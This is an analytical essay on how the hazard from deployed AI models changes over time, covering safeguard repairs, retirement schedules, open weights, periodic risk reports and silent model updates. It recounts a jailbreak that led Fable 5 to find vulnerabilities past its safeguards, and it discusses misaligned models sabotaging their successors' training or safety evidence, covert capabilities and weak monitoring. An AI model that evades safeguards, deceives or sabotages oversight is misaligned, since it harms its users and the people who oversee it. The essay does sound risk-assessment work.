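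Fixing the flaws that one model can exploit also reduces the risk from later models with the same ability. Suppose a private model reaches some level of hacking skill in January, and somebody publishes the weights of an equally skilled model in July. If software firms spend those six months fixing the flaws that such models can find, the hazard of the first model falls as it ages, and the second model's hazard is lower from the day of its release. A capability test would give both models the same score, so anyone who converted that score into expected harm at January's rate would overestimate the risk from the second model.

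The buffer may be short, though. According to The Decoder, AISI put the gap between open and leading models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The buffer can be longer than this gap if forecasts are clear enough for preparation to start before the leading model exists, but even a year or so is little time to overhaul the security of a country's infrastructure.

Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail if several new threats arrive within a few years, if infrastructure operators prove very hard to change, or if somebody finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse, since societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools. She is much less confident that adaptation would help with machines more capable than people, which societies have never faced.

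### Where defences act

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. The paper defines adaptation as action on the last three steps, with the capability and its spread held fixed. The framework therefore suits a model with frozen weights, since adaptation doesn't require changing the model.

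One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent message tailored to a particular employee. They describe three kinds of intervention:

- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The company could hide its staff's contact details.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff and let very few people open sensitive files.
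- Remedy reduces the damage after a success. The company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't rely on what was stolen.

The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. If avoidance cuts attempts by 20 per cent, defence halves the success rate and remedy removes a quarter of the damage from each success, the remaining harm is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.3, or 30 per cent of the original. Avoidance and defence lower the hazard rate, but remedy lowers the severity of each event, so its effect would not appear in a count of events.

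Bernardi and colleagues point to road safety as a precedent. In the United Kingdom, pedestrian collisions rose and later fell, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Smoking is less encouraging, because society took decades to act after the harm was widely understood. For AI, they recommend repeatedly assessing risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and measuring the results. This cycle can stall if people disagree about the problem, institutions lack the money or skill to respond, or countries don't coordinate.

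They also apply the framework to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, where Toner has little confidence in adaptation. The measures they suggest include limits on automation in high-stakes decisions and rigorous audits. But they present all their examples as illustrations and do not claim that any particular measure would work. The argument for adaptation shows that A could fall below 1, but neither paper measures how much any defence has lowered the hazard of an AI model.

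### Repairs, and nineteen days out of service

Two Anthropic models had the same weights and the same age but different hazards, because their safeguards differed. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and both came out on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

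Anthropic, the US government, AISI and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

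The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for a group of US organisations the government had approved, as ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported.

In life-table terms, Fable 5's exposure was interrupted. By 1 July the model was 22 days old, but the public had been able to use it for only about three of those days. Dividing incidents by calendar time would therefore make its early risk look misleadingly low. Demographers avoid the same mistake with emigrants by counting only the time each person spends in the country. The equivalent for AI models is to divide incidents by actual use.

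The hazard changed as well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stops the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's software passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the fix also moves some use from one model generation to another.

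It is unclear how much harm the repair prevented. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one exploit. If that is right, an attacker without Fable 5 could have got the same help from another model. Anthropic made this point as part of its objection to the suspension, but it also limits how much harm the company can claim its fix prevented.

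Repairs don't guarantee a steady fall in hazard. Anthropic considers it likely that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The hazard would then jump and stay high until the company fixed the problem. Suppose a jailbreak makes a model's hazard 50 times as high. If the repair takes three days, the year's total hazard rises by about 40 per cent. If it takes 30 days, the total is about five times as high. Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock, and how quickly that team works could matter as much as how strong the safeguards are at release.

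### How long commercial models stay in service

Developers retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the retirement dates, and most of the older model names include a version date. By early December 2026, Anthropic had removed every Claude version dated before October 2025 from its own platforms. The eleven dated versions it has retired lasted 12 to 25 months from their version dates, with a median of 14. Anthropic commits to keeping its newest models available for about a year. For example, it will not retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027.

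For OpenAI's models, the table below combines OpenAI's schedule with release dates from endoflife.date, a community site that tracks when software support ends.

| Model | Start | End of access through the developer's interface | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | August 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 29 |
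| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | March 2026 | August 2026 | 5 |

Service lives seem to be getting shorter, partly because of which models are counted. GPT-5.3 Chat lasted five months, while GPT-5.4, released two days later, is still in service. Among recent generations, only the short-lived models have been retired, so an average over retired models is too low. Statisticians call the unfinished service lives censored. They keep them in the data, counting the time so far as exposure and leaving the end date open.

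A model can also be retired on different dates in different services. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Standard deployments on Microsoft's cloud were due to end on 31 March, according to an answer Patel (2026) received on Microsoft's support forum, and two versions remain available through OpenAI's API until 14 January 2027. Google's cloud documentation, *Model versions and lifecycle*, originally gave Gemini 2.0 Flash one year, until 5 February 2026. For customers of the Gemini API, another Google service, the shutdown date was 1 June, according to AI Tools History Archive's *AI API deprecations and model retirements*. An analyst who used the first retirement date in either case would underestimate the model's service life.

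Retiring a model is more like emigration than death, because the model may stay in use somewhere or return later. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. A model that returned after three years would need a new test first, because its users would have tools developed in the meantime.

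When users move to a newer model, some of the harm moves with them. Take the generation from the earlier example, with hazard rates of 1, 2 and 3, and suppose that use falls from 1 unit to 0.5 and then to 0.1. The model causes 1 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.3 expected events. A tester who assumed the release rate and full use throughout would have predicted 3, so the lifetime total is lower than predicted even though the hazard rate tripled. But the missing 1.4 units of use have probably gone to a successor. If its hazard rate is 2, they cause another 2.8 events. Had use of the old model stayed at 1 unit, it would have caused 6 events, so the shift cuts the old model's total by 3.7 but the total for both models by only 0.9, to 5.1.

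The mix of users can change too. If ordinary customers switch quickly to a newer model while criminals stay because they have a jailbreak that works, the average hazard per task rises even though nobody has improved a tool or weakened a safeguard. The hazard could instead fall if criminals are quick to adopt the most capable model.

### Published weights have no retirement date

A developer can't repair or withdraw a model after publishing its weights. Use of the model will probably decline as better free models appear, but nobody can stop it entirely, and only defences in the outside world can reliably lower the hazard.

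Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows why this worries evaluators. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for leading US models, according to Forkast. It still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. AISI sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in the growing cyber skills of such models.

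Before publishing the weights of the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent, so the removal reversed about a sixth of the increase between versions. Moonshot offered the model through its own apps in October and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The weights became public that month.

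Reducing the hacking material in training probably protects a model for longer than training it to refuse. Bernardi and colleagues count unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model, among the safeguards that are harder to undo. Restoring a missing skill means teaching it to the model, which takes more work than switching off a refusal. But a model that still scores 81 per cent may not need much teaching. In the product formula, Moonshot lowered h(0, c) somewhat but gained no control over A or N.

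Withdrawing a hosted model may not eliminate its abilities. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 would keep some of Fable's abilities even after Anthropic withdrew Fable.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

AI medical devices provide a record of how failures are spread over the years after authorisation. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to its recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once, in 182 recall events. Of these events, 79 (43.4 per cent) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared through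 the same main route, which doesn't require prospective tests on people. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the numbers.

The 43.4 per cent figure overstates how early recalls come, because many of the devices were too new to have been recalled late. Lee and colleagues also calculated a survival curve, which corrects for this by counting each device only for as long as they observed it. The last column below converts their curve into yearly rates of first recall among devices not yet recalled.

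| Time since clearance | Devices still without a recall at the end | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 96.6% | 3.5% |
| Years 2 and 3 | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 91.8% | 0.9% |

The rate falls by nearly three-quarters, but a pooled rate can fall even when each device's risk stays constant. Suppose a tenth of the devices have a yearly rate of 30 per cent and the others 0.5 per cent. The pooled rate starts at about 3.5 per cent and falls to about 1.5 per cent after four years, because most of the risky devices have already been recalled. The later rates also come only from devices cleared earlier. If devices cleared in 2018 were safer than those cleared in 2023, that alone would flatten the curve.

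A later study supports the first of these explanations, though weakly. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorisation until recall or the end of August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days, so fewer than half of the recalls came in the first year. For a typical radiology device with no clinical study and no reported safety problems, the team estimated the chance of a recall at 1.23 per cent by 90 days, 2.47 per cent by 180 and 4.91 per cent by 365. The chance grows almost exactly in proportion to time, which implies a nearly constant hazard. However, the one-year estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 16.8 per cent.

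A regulator who oversees hundreds of AI products can expect many of the bad ones to be identified in the first years. That doesn't mean that a particular frozen general-purpose model becomes safer with every month it survives. As with the hidden flaw discussed earlier, a clean record lowers only the estimate of the model's hazard.

In the device studies, weak evidence before release is associated with problems afterwards. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall in the analysis by Lee and colleagues. The studies also show that faults found early can still take years to fix. Of the 182 recalls, 108 were unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

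The recall data have other limits as a guide to general-purpose models. A recall marks the date on which a manufacturer acts on a fault, which may come long after the first harm or before any harm at all. Lee and colleagues had to leave out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, so the data omit faults repaired that way. A device that reads X-rays has one use and few people try to make it fail, whereas a chatbot has millions of uses and some people work hard to make it misbehave. Even among medical devices, Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem in recalled products concerned how people used them. General-purpose models allow far more kinds of use, so such problems could keep appearing for longer.

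### What incident records would have to contain

Calculating a hazard rate by age for AI models requires the number of harmful events, the date and exact model version of each, and the amount of use that version had at the time. Without the amount of use, a list of incidents can give the wrong trend. If a model causes 10 incidents over 50 million tasks in its first quarter and 12 over 200 million in its fourth, the count rises by a fifth, but the hazard falls by 70 per cent, from 0.2 to 0.06 per million tasks.

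A missing version is just as serious. An entry that names only a product, such as ChatGPT, can't go into any cell of the table, because the company changes the model behind the product. Even "GPT-4o" covers several dated versions with different weights. The cause of a harm may also be unclear. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI's part in a harm is often indirect and diffuse, far more so than smoking's.

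They recommended in 2024 that governments set up incident reporting systems, and suggested that companies could be required to report aggregate usage. Aggregate figures would not be enough for this purpose, because they combine new models with old ones. Companies could instead report usage separately for each model they host. Anthropic already lets customers download their own usage broken down by model, so it must keep such records.

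Even where manufacturers must report, the medical data still take a lot of work to compile. Ren and colleagues had to search for devices by name in a US database of adverse events and on the websites of regulators in 18 European countries. Of the 909 European safety notices that matched, only 179 were left after they removed duplicates and notices about things like accessories. Both device studies measure time since authorisation rather than the number of patients examined, so neither gives a hazard per use.

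Nobody knows how much models with published weights are used. Download counts are a poor measure, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

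## The case for assessing all deployed models on fixed dates

A developer with poor records of how each model's risk changes over time can assess all the models it has in use on one date, then do so again a few months later. If better tools have made an old model more dangerous, or customers have moved to a new one, the next assessment should detect the change even if nobody predicted it. In a June progress report, METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of single models at public release.

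### Why one assessment should cover every model

Models that each pass a separate assessment can together pose too much risk. Suppose a developer accepts up to 0.01 expected severe events per quarter from any one model and has five models in service, each at 0.008. All five pass, but their combined total is 0.04 expected severe events per quarter. Assessing all the models together also accounts for users who switch between them, since it includes their tasks whichever model they use.

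Models often share safeguards, so a single fault can raise the hazard of several generations on the same day. This would appear on a Lexis diagram as a vertical streak, like the one for the 1918 influenza. The release tests of all those models would go out of date together.

Companies also use models before they release them. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic considers sabotage by a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend). For the near term, it expects this risk to apply mostly inside major AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A test at public release comes after this internal use has begun. It also treats each generation separately, although sabotage by one generation could raise the hazard of the next.

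METR has tried such an assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The report assesses the risk from misaligned agents that the companies themselves were using. METR chose the period without regard to release dates.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, no longer has the testing triggers of version 2.2. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months and does not require one for each new release. A Risk Report describes the situation on a coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. It covers two groups of models:

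- every model that is publicly deployed on the coverage date
- internal models that, in Anthropic's judgement by the time of publication, could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier Risk Report

The second group always includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It includes other internal models only if the company decides they are risky enough.

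For each model, Anthropic has to present the test results and the safeguards, then estimate the risk that remains with them in place. It must admit any significant absolute risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. For the months since the last Risk Report, it also has to describe any lapses in its safeguards and say whether its decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable.

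When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis rather than wait for the next report. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish an analysis of that model too. Staff may have started using the model well before then.

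The second Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's implications for cybersecurity. METR's reviews refer to the models as of 15 July, so Anthropic seems to have used the full 30 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that a month is now a long time in AI. Anthropic explains the delay in the policy's changelog. It wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months, which is harder if staff have to work in last-minute changes.

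A Risk Report comes closer to a period measure than any other existing practice, because it covers models of every age that are in service at the same time. It still differs in two ways. Anthropic gives its overall conclusions in words such as "low", which nobody can add up, and a coverage date is an instant, whereas demographers count deaths over a year or more. For example, Fable 5 was suspended on 20 June, so a report with that coverage date would have included it only if Anthropic judged its internal use risky enough. METR's four-week window is less vulnerable to such accidents of timing.

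Even a numerical total for all models on 15 July would not give the lifetime total for any of them. Fable 5 was 36 days old on that date, so any figures for older ages would have to come from earlier Claude models, which had different abilities and users.

A series of Risk Reports could fill in more of the diagonal. If their coverage dates were six months apart, Fable 5 would appear at the age of about one month, seven months and perhaps thirteen months. To add up its risk, a reader would need a separate entry for Fable 5 in each report, with a rate and the amount of use since the last entry. The policy calls for an assessment of each model, but it lets Anthropic analyse similar models together and doesn't require rates or usage figures.

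Later reports can at least correct earlier ones. While preparing the August report, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. According to the same blog post, this retroactively worsened its assessment for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A release test of the models concerned would not have included a later reassessment. But eleven months is nearly twice the longest interval between Risk Reports, so a regular schedule doesn't guarantee that anyone finds a fault quickly.

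### METR's review of the July judgement

The August report raised Anthropic's rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the argument on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about has low expected harm, that severe hidden misalignment in all situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

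METR published a review of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

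Their most serious doubt is whether the method would detect a higher risk. A method that usually gives "low" whether the risk is high or low provides little evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high, and the method gives "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 70 per cent of the time when it is high. After a "low" result, that chance falls only to about 16 per cent. A second "low" from the same method six months later would probably add even less, since the method would tend to miss the same things again.

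Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, so they checked the reasoning without testing the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions in response to its comments.

METR had much more access for its next review, on automated AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a judgement that a model's ability is limited depends on its distance from the threshold, and in this field that distance may have disappeared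 by the coverage date.

Outsiders can't check much of this. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, though METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own view instead of trusting the evaluators' judgement. Cotra works at METR but writes in a personal capacity.

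### How long can limited ability keep the risk low?

A judgement about one frozen model can hold until people learn to get much more out of it, but a judgement about all of a company's models can lapse as soon as the company adds a stronger one. So METR's agreement should hold for longer as a statement about Anthropic's models as of 15 July than as a statement about Anthropic.

Anthropic treats limited ability as a temporary argument. It accepts in its policy that a case for ruling out sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk gets harder to rule out, it expects developers to add monitoring, restrictions on what models may do, and evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive. Jurkovic and colleagues found these parts of the case less convincing. If abilities grow faster than these parts improve, the conclusion will lose its main support before they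 can replace it.

There are signs that this could happen within months. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. At that pace, the six months between Risk Reports cover as much development as a year did before. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' AI R&D capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic has the same problem, because its best task-based tests of research ability have become too easy for its models.

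The Risk Report lists among its limitations that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk "even over a horizon of months", because AI systems that improve themselves might quickly become powerful enough to overthrow governments. That would be a reason to distrust every kind of forecast, including one attached to a release test. It is a weaker reason to distrust a forecast about a model whose weights are already frozen, unless that model is doing the improving.

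Anthropic could return to a shorter interval. Its first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months. One round finished three days late, and Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that it moved to six months to avoid rushed tests that understate what the models can do. A shorter interval can therefore make each assessment less accurate, though a longer one leaves more time for things to change.

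Another option is to let a judgement expire when some condition fails, whatever the date. Anthropic tried this in a forerunner of the Risk Reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which judged the risk from models deployed as of that summer. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the judgement also applied to future models within a specified scope. It would expire with the first model outside that scope. The separate analyses in version 3.4 work in a similar way, but somebody still has to recognise that a new model is significantly more capable.

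Waiting can also strengthen a judgement about a frozen model, because a few months of use can supply evidence that was missing at the start. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covered automated research and found the evidence inadequate. One weakness was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, namely METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

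### The European Code follows each model separately

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, from July 2025, sets duties for each model that apply throughout that model's lifecycle. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones.

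Before a signatory puts such a model on the market, it carries out a full risk assessment and prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the signatory must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wanted something very similar.

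Between full assessments, the signatory runs lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points it sets in advance. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, the computation used per answer, or the tools the model can use. After release, the signatory monitors the model through sources such as user feedback, incident reports, bug bounties and public forums. It also gives independent evaluators access so they can look for risks it has missed.

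The signatory must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the original justification. The Code's examples include:

- new tools, further training or more computation per answer
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss with this model or a similar one
- better test methods, or other evidence that the first assessment was materially inaccurate

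This list covers many of the reasons a model's hazard might rise with age, and it comes closer to a cohort measure than anything in Anthropic's policy. The schedule is weaker for old models. A signatory has to update the Model Report at least every six months only for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed, or if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month. An old model in a stable product may therefore go without a scheduled update for the rest of its service life, even if attackers are getting better at using it. The provider has to notice that change in attackers' skill through monitoring.

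| | What it follows | Schedule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | All public models and some internal ones, at one company | Every three to six months | Totals for any one generation |
| EU Code of Practice | One model throughout its lifecycle | Before release, at trigger points, and every six months for some models | A total across models |
| METR's pilot | The most capable internal models at four companies | One four-week window | Older models and later months |

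A regulator backs the Code. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and the company can rewrite it, as it did five times between February and July 2026.

However, the Act gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025. Under its current schedule, OpenAI will have removed GPT-4 and GPT-4o from its developer interface by then.

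Documents written to comply with regulation may also provide weaker safeguards for internal use than voluntary ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's separate framework for regulatory compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends this as necessary for flexibility.

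### What a fixed date can miss

A model released the day after a coverage date may be in use for months before a Risk Report covers it. The August report's coverage date is 15 July. If the next report comes out six months later, in mid-February 2027, a model released on 16 July will have been in use for about seven months. Anthropic still publishes a system card for a new model, and a large jump in ability requires a separate analysis. But a new public model with the same ability and weaker safeguards would not require that analysis, although its hazard could be much higher. A model with a service life as short as GPT-5.3 Chat's five months might never appear in a Risk Report.

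Embedded evaluators could narrow this gap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that the company has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Evaluators working inside the company can learn of a new internal model when staff start using it. Jurkovic and colleagues had to wait for a finished document, and their review appeared more than three months after the coverage date.

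Grouping models can hide an old one that is getting more dangerous. Suppose five older models are each expected to cause one event between two reports. By the next report, better safeguards have halved that figure for four of them, but criminals have found a lasting jailbreak for the fifth, which is now expected to cause three. The group's total is still five, so anyone who looks only at the total will miss that the fifth model needs attention at once.

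The misalignment section of the August report is more than 65 pages long, and only about one page covers models other than Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. This is probably a sensible use of effort for misalignment, because older models are generally less able to deceive anyone and Anthropic has to justify its groupings. The same shortcut would be riskier for misuse by customers, because an old model with a known jailbreak can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger model with good safeguards.

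Finally, a low total today may come from low use. Suppose the models in service cause 0.01 expected severe events this quarter, and use then doubles every quarter while the hazard per task stays the same. The expected total over the next four quarters is 0.30 events, thirty times the current figure. Some growth is likely, because Calvin's list of complaints includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion in computing, though part of that will go into training. The policy calls for Anthropic to set out its plans for monitoring future risk, but not to forecast use.

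Even a constant low risk accumulates. If "low" meant a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in each half-year, a developer could correctly report low risk ten times in a row, and the chance of at least one catastrophe over those five years would be 9.6 per cent. To estimate the risk of keeping a model in service for another year, the developer would have to put a number on "low" and multiply it by a forecast of use. Fixed-date assessment was supposed to make that projection unnecessary.

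## Whether the deployed system remains the one that was tested

A forecast of a model's risk assumes that the same model stays in service, and so does a plan to test it again in six months. Life tables can take this for granted, since a man of 66 is the same man who was 65 a year earlier. But a customer of an AI company sends requests to a name, and the company decides what answers them. Four kinds of change can make the system in service differ from the one in the test report:

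- The provider puts new weights behind an old name.
- The provider keeps the weights but changes the instructions, filters or hardware around them.
- The system remembers or learns from what happens during use.
- Different people use it, or people use it for different tasks.

### New weights under an old name

DeepSeek has offered software developers a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) shows that the name stayed the same through ten releases in nineteen months. Such a name is an alias, which points to whichever version the provider currently recommends. Aliases are convenient because a customer's software gets each new version automatically.

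A model name that looks specific can also be redirected to a different model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) records that Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October.

An analyst who tracks a model by its name instead of its weights gets the wrong age pattern. The earlier model had hazard rates of 1, 2 and 3. If the provider replaces it after two quarters with a successor that keeps the name and has a rate of 1.5 at release, the rates under that name are 1, 2 and 1.5. The hazard then seems to fall in the third quarter, although the first model's hazard was still rising when it left service.

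Many providers also offer dated names, which should each refer to one fixed version. Facchini tested how reliable such names are by having language models act as a venture fund. Each model decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, two had been retired, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the audit.

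Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its dated name. Given identical prompts, it still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four-fifths as strongly as before, and its overall pattern of bias differed significantly. Facchini can't tell what OpenAI changed. The 2025 audit also didn't record which version answered, so the evidence that both audits tested the same version is the model name in the code that sent the requests.

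All 16 of Facchini's test runs, across every model, favoured the elite founders. Earlier generations may therefore be a fair guide to the direction of a bias in later ones but are a poor guide to its size. In their documents, providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes and retirements. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised.

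### What outsiders can verify

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 audit, examined the public documentation of 13 providers, of which seven develop models and six host them. The audit looked for a chain of custody, a term that courts use for the record showing that an exhibit is the same item the police collected. For an AI model, the chain requires three things:

- The safety evaluation identifies the exact version that the developer tested.
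- The interface tells users which version is answering them.
- The provider explains which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or narrow its earlier safety claims.

None of the 13 providers met the full standard. The audit also reports four small experiments on deployed systems. The first examined answers that steer the user towards something safer without refusing outright. The second compared services that offer DeepSeek V3, the third changed the language of requests within a single deployment, and the fourth repeated requests over 30 days with randomness turned off. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the service, the language and time. Because no public record ties these systems to a tested version, the audit could not determine what caused the differences.

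Only the 30-day probe concerns ageing. A model that is less safe in one language than in another may have been so at release, in which case a test in the wrong language would have misestimated h(0, c).

Abraham and Bucknall conducted a separate audit of nine developers and seven hosts. Their results for the developers show where the chain breaks.

| What the public could find | Developers, out of 9 |
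|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of names that fix one exact version | 5 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way to match a model's response to the evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 |

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a version dated 7 August 2025, but OpenAI doesn't say in the report whether the scores come from that version. Anthropic partly avoids this problem because it tested the final version of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of its results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Those scores may not come from the released model, but reporting the highest is a cautious choice because it leaves a safety margin.

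A missing link doesn't prove that a provider has swapped anything. Abraham and Bucknall measured only what outsiders can see, and evaluators inside a company could check much more. At least some cases also have a technical solution. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that nothing has changed.

Outsiders can also look for changes directly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a program that sends a model the single letter "x" every hour and records the probabilities of the possible first tokens in its reply. A lasting shift in those probabilities means something has changed. Over more than four months, the program tracked 189 endpoints (each is one model as offered by one provider). It flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected models with published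 weights, which many companies host. It flagged none among 19 OpenAI endpoints. That is compatible with Facchini's result for GPT-4.1, because the program ignored small shifts and ran for a shorter time.

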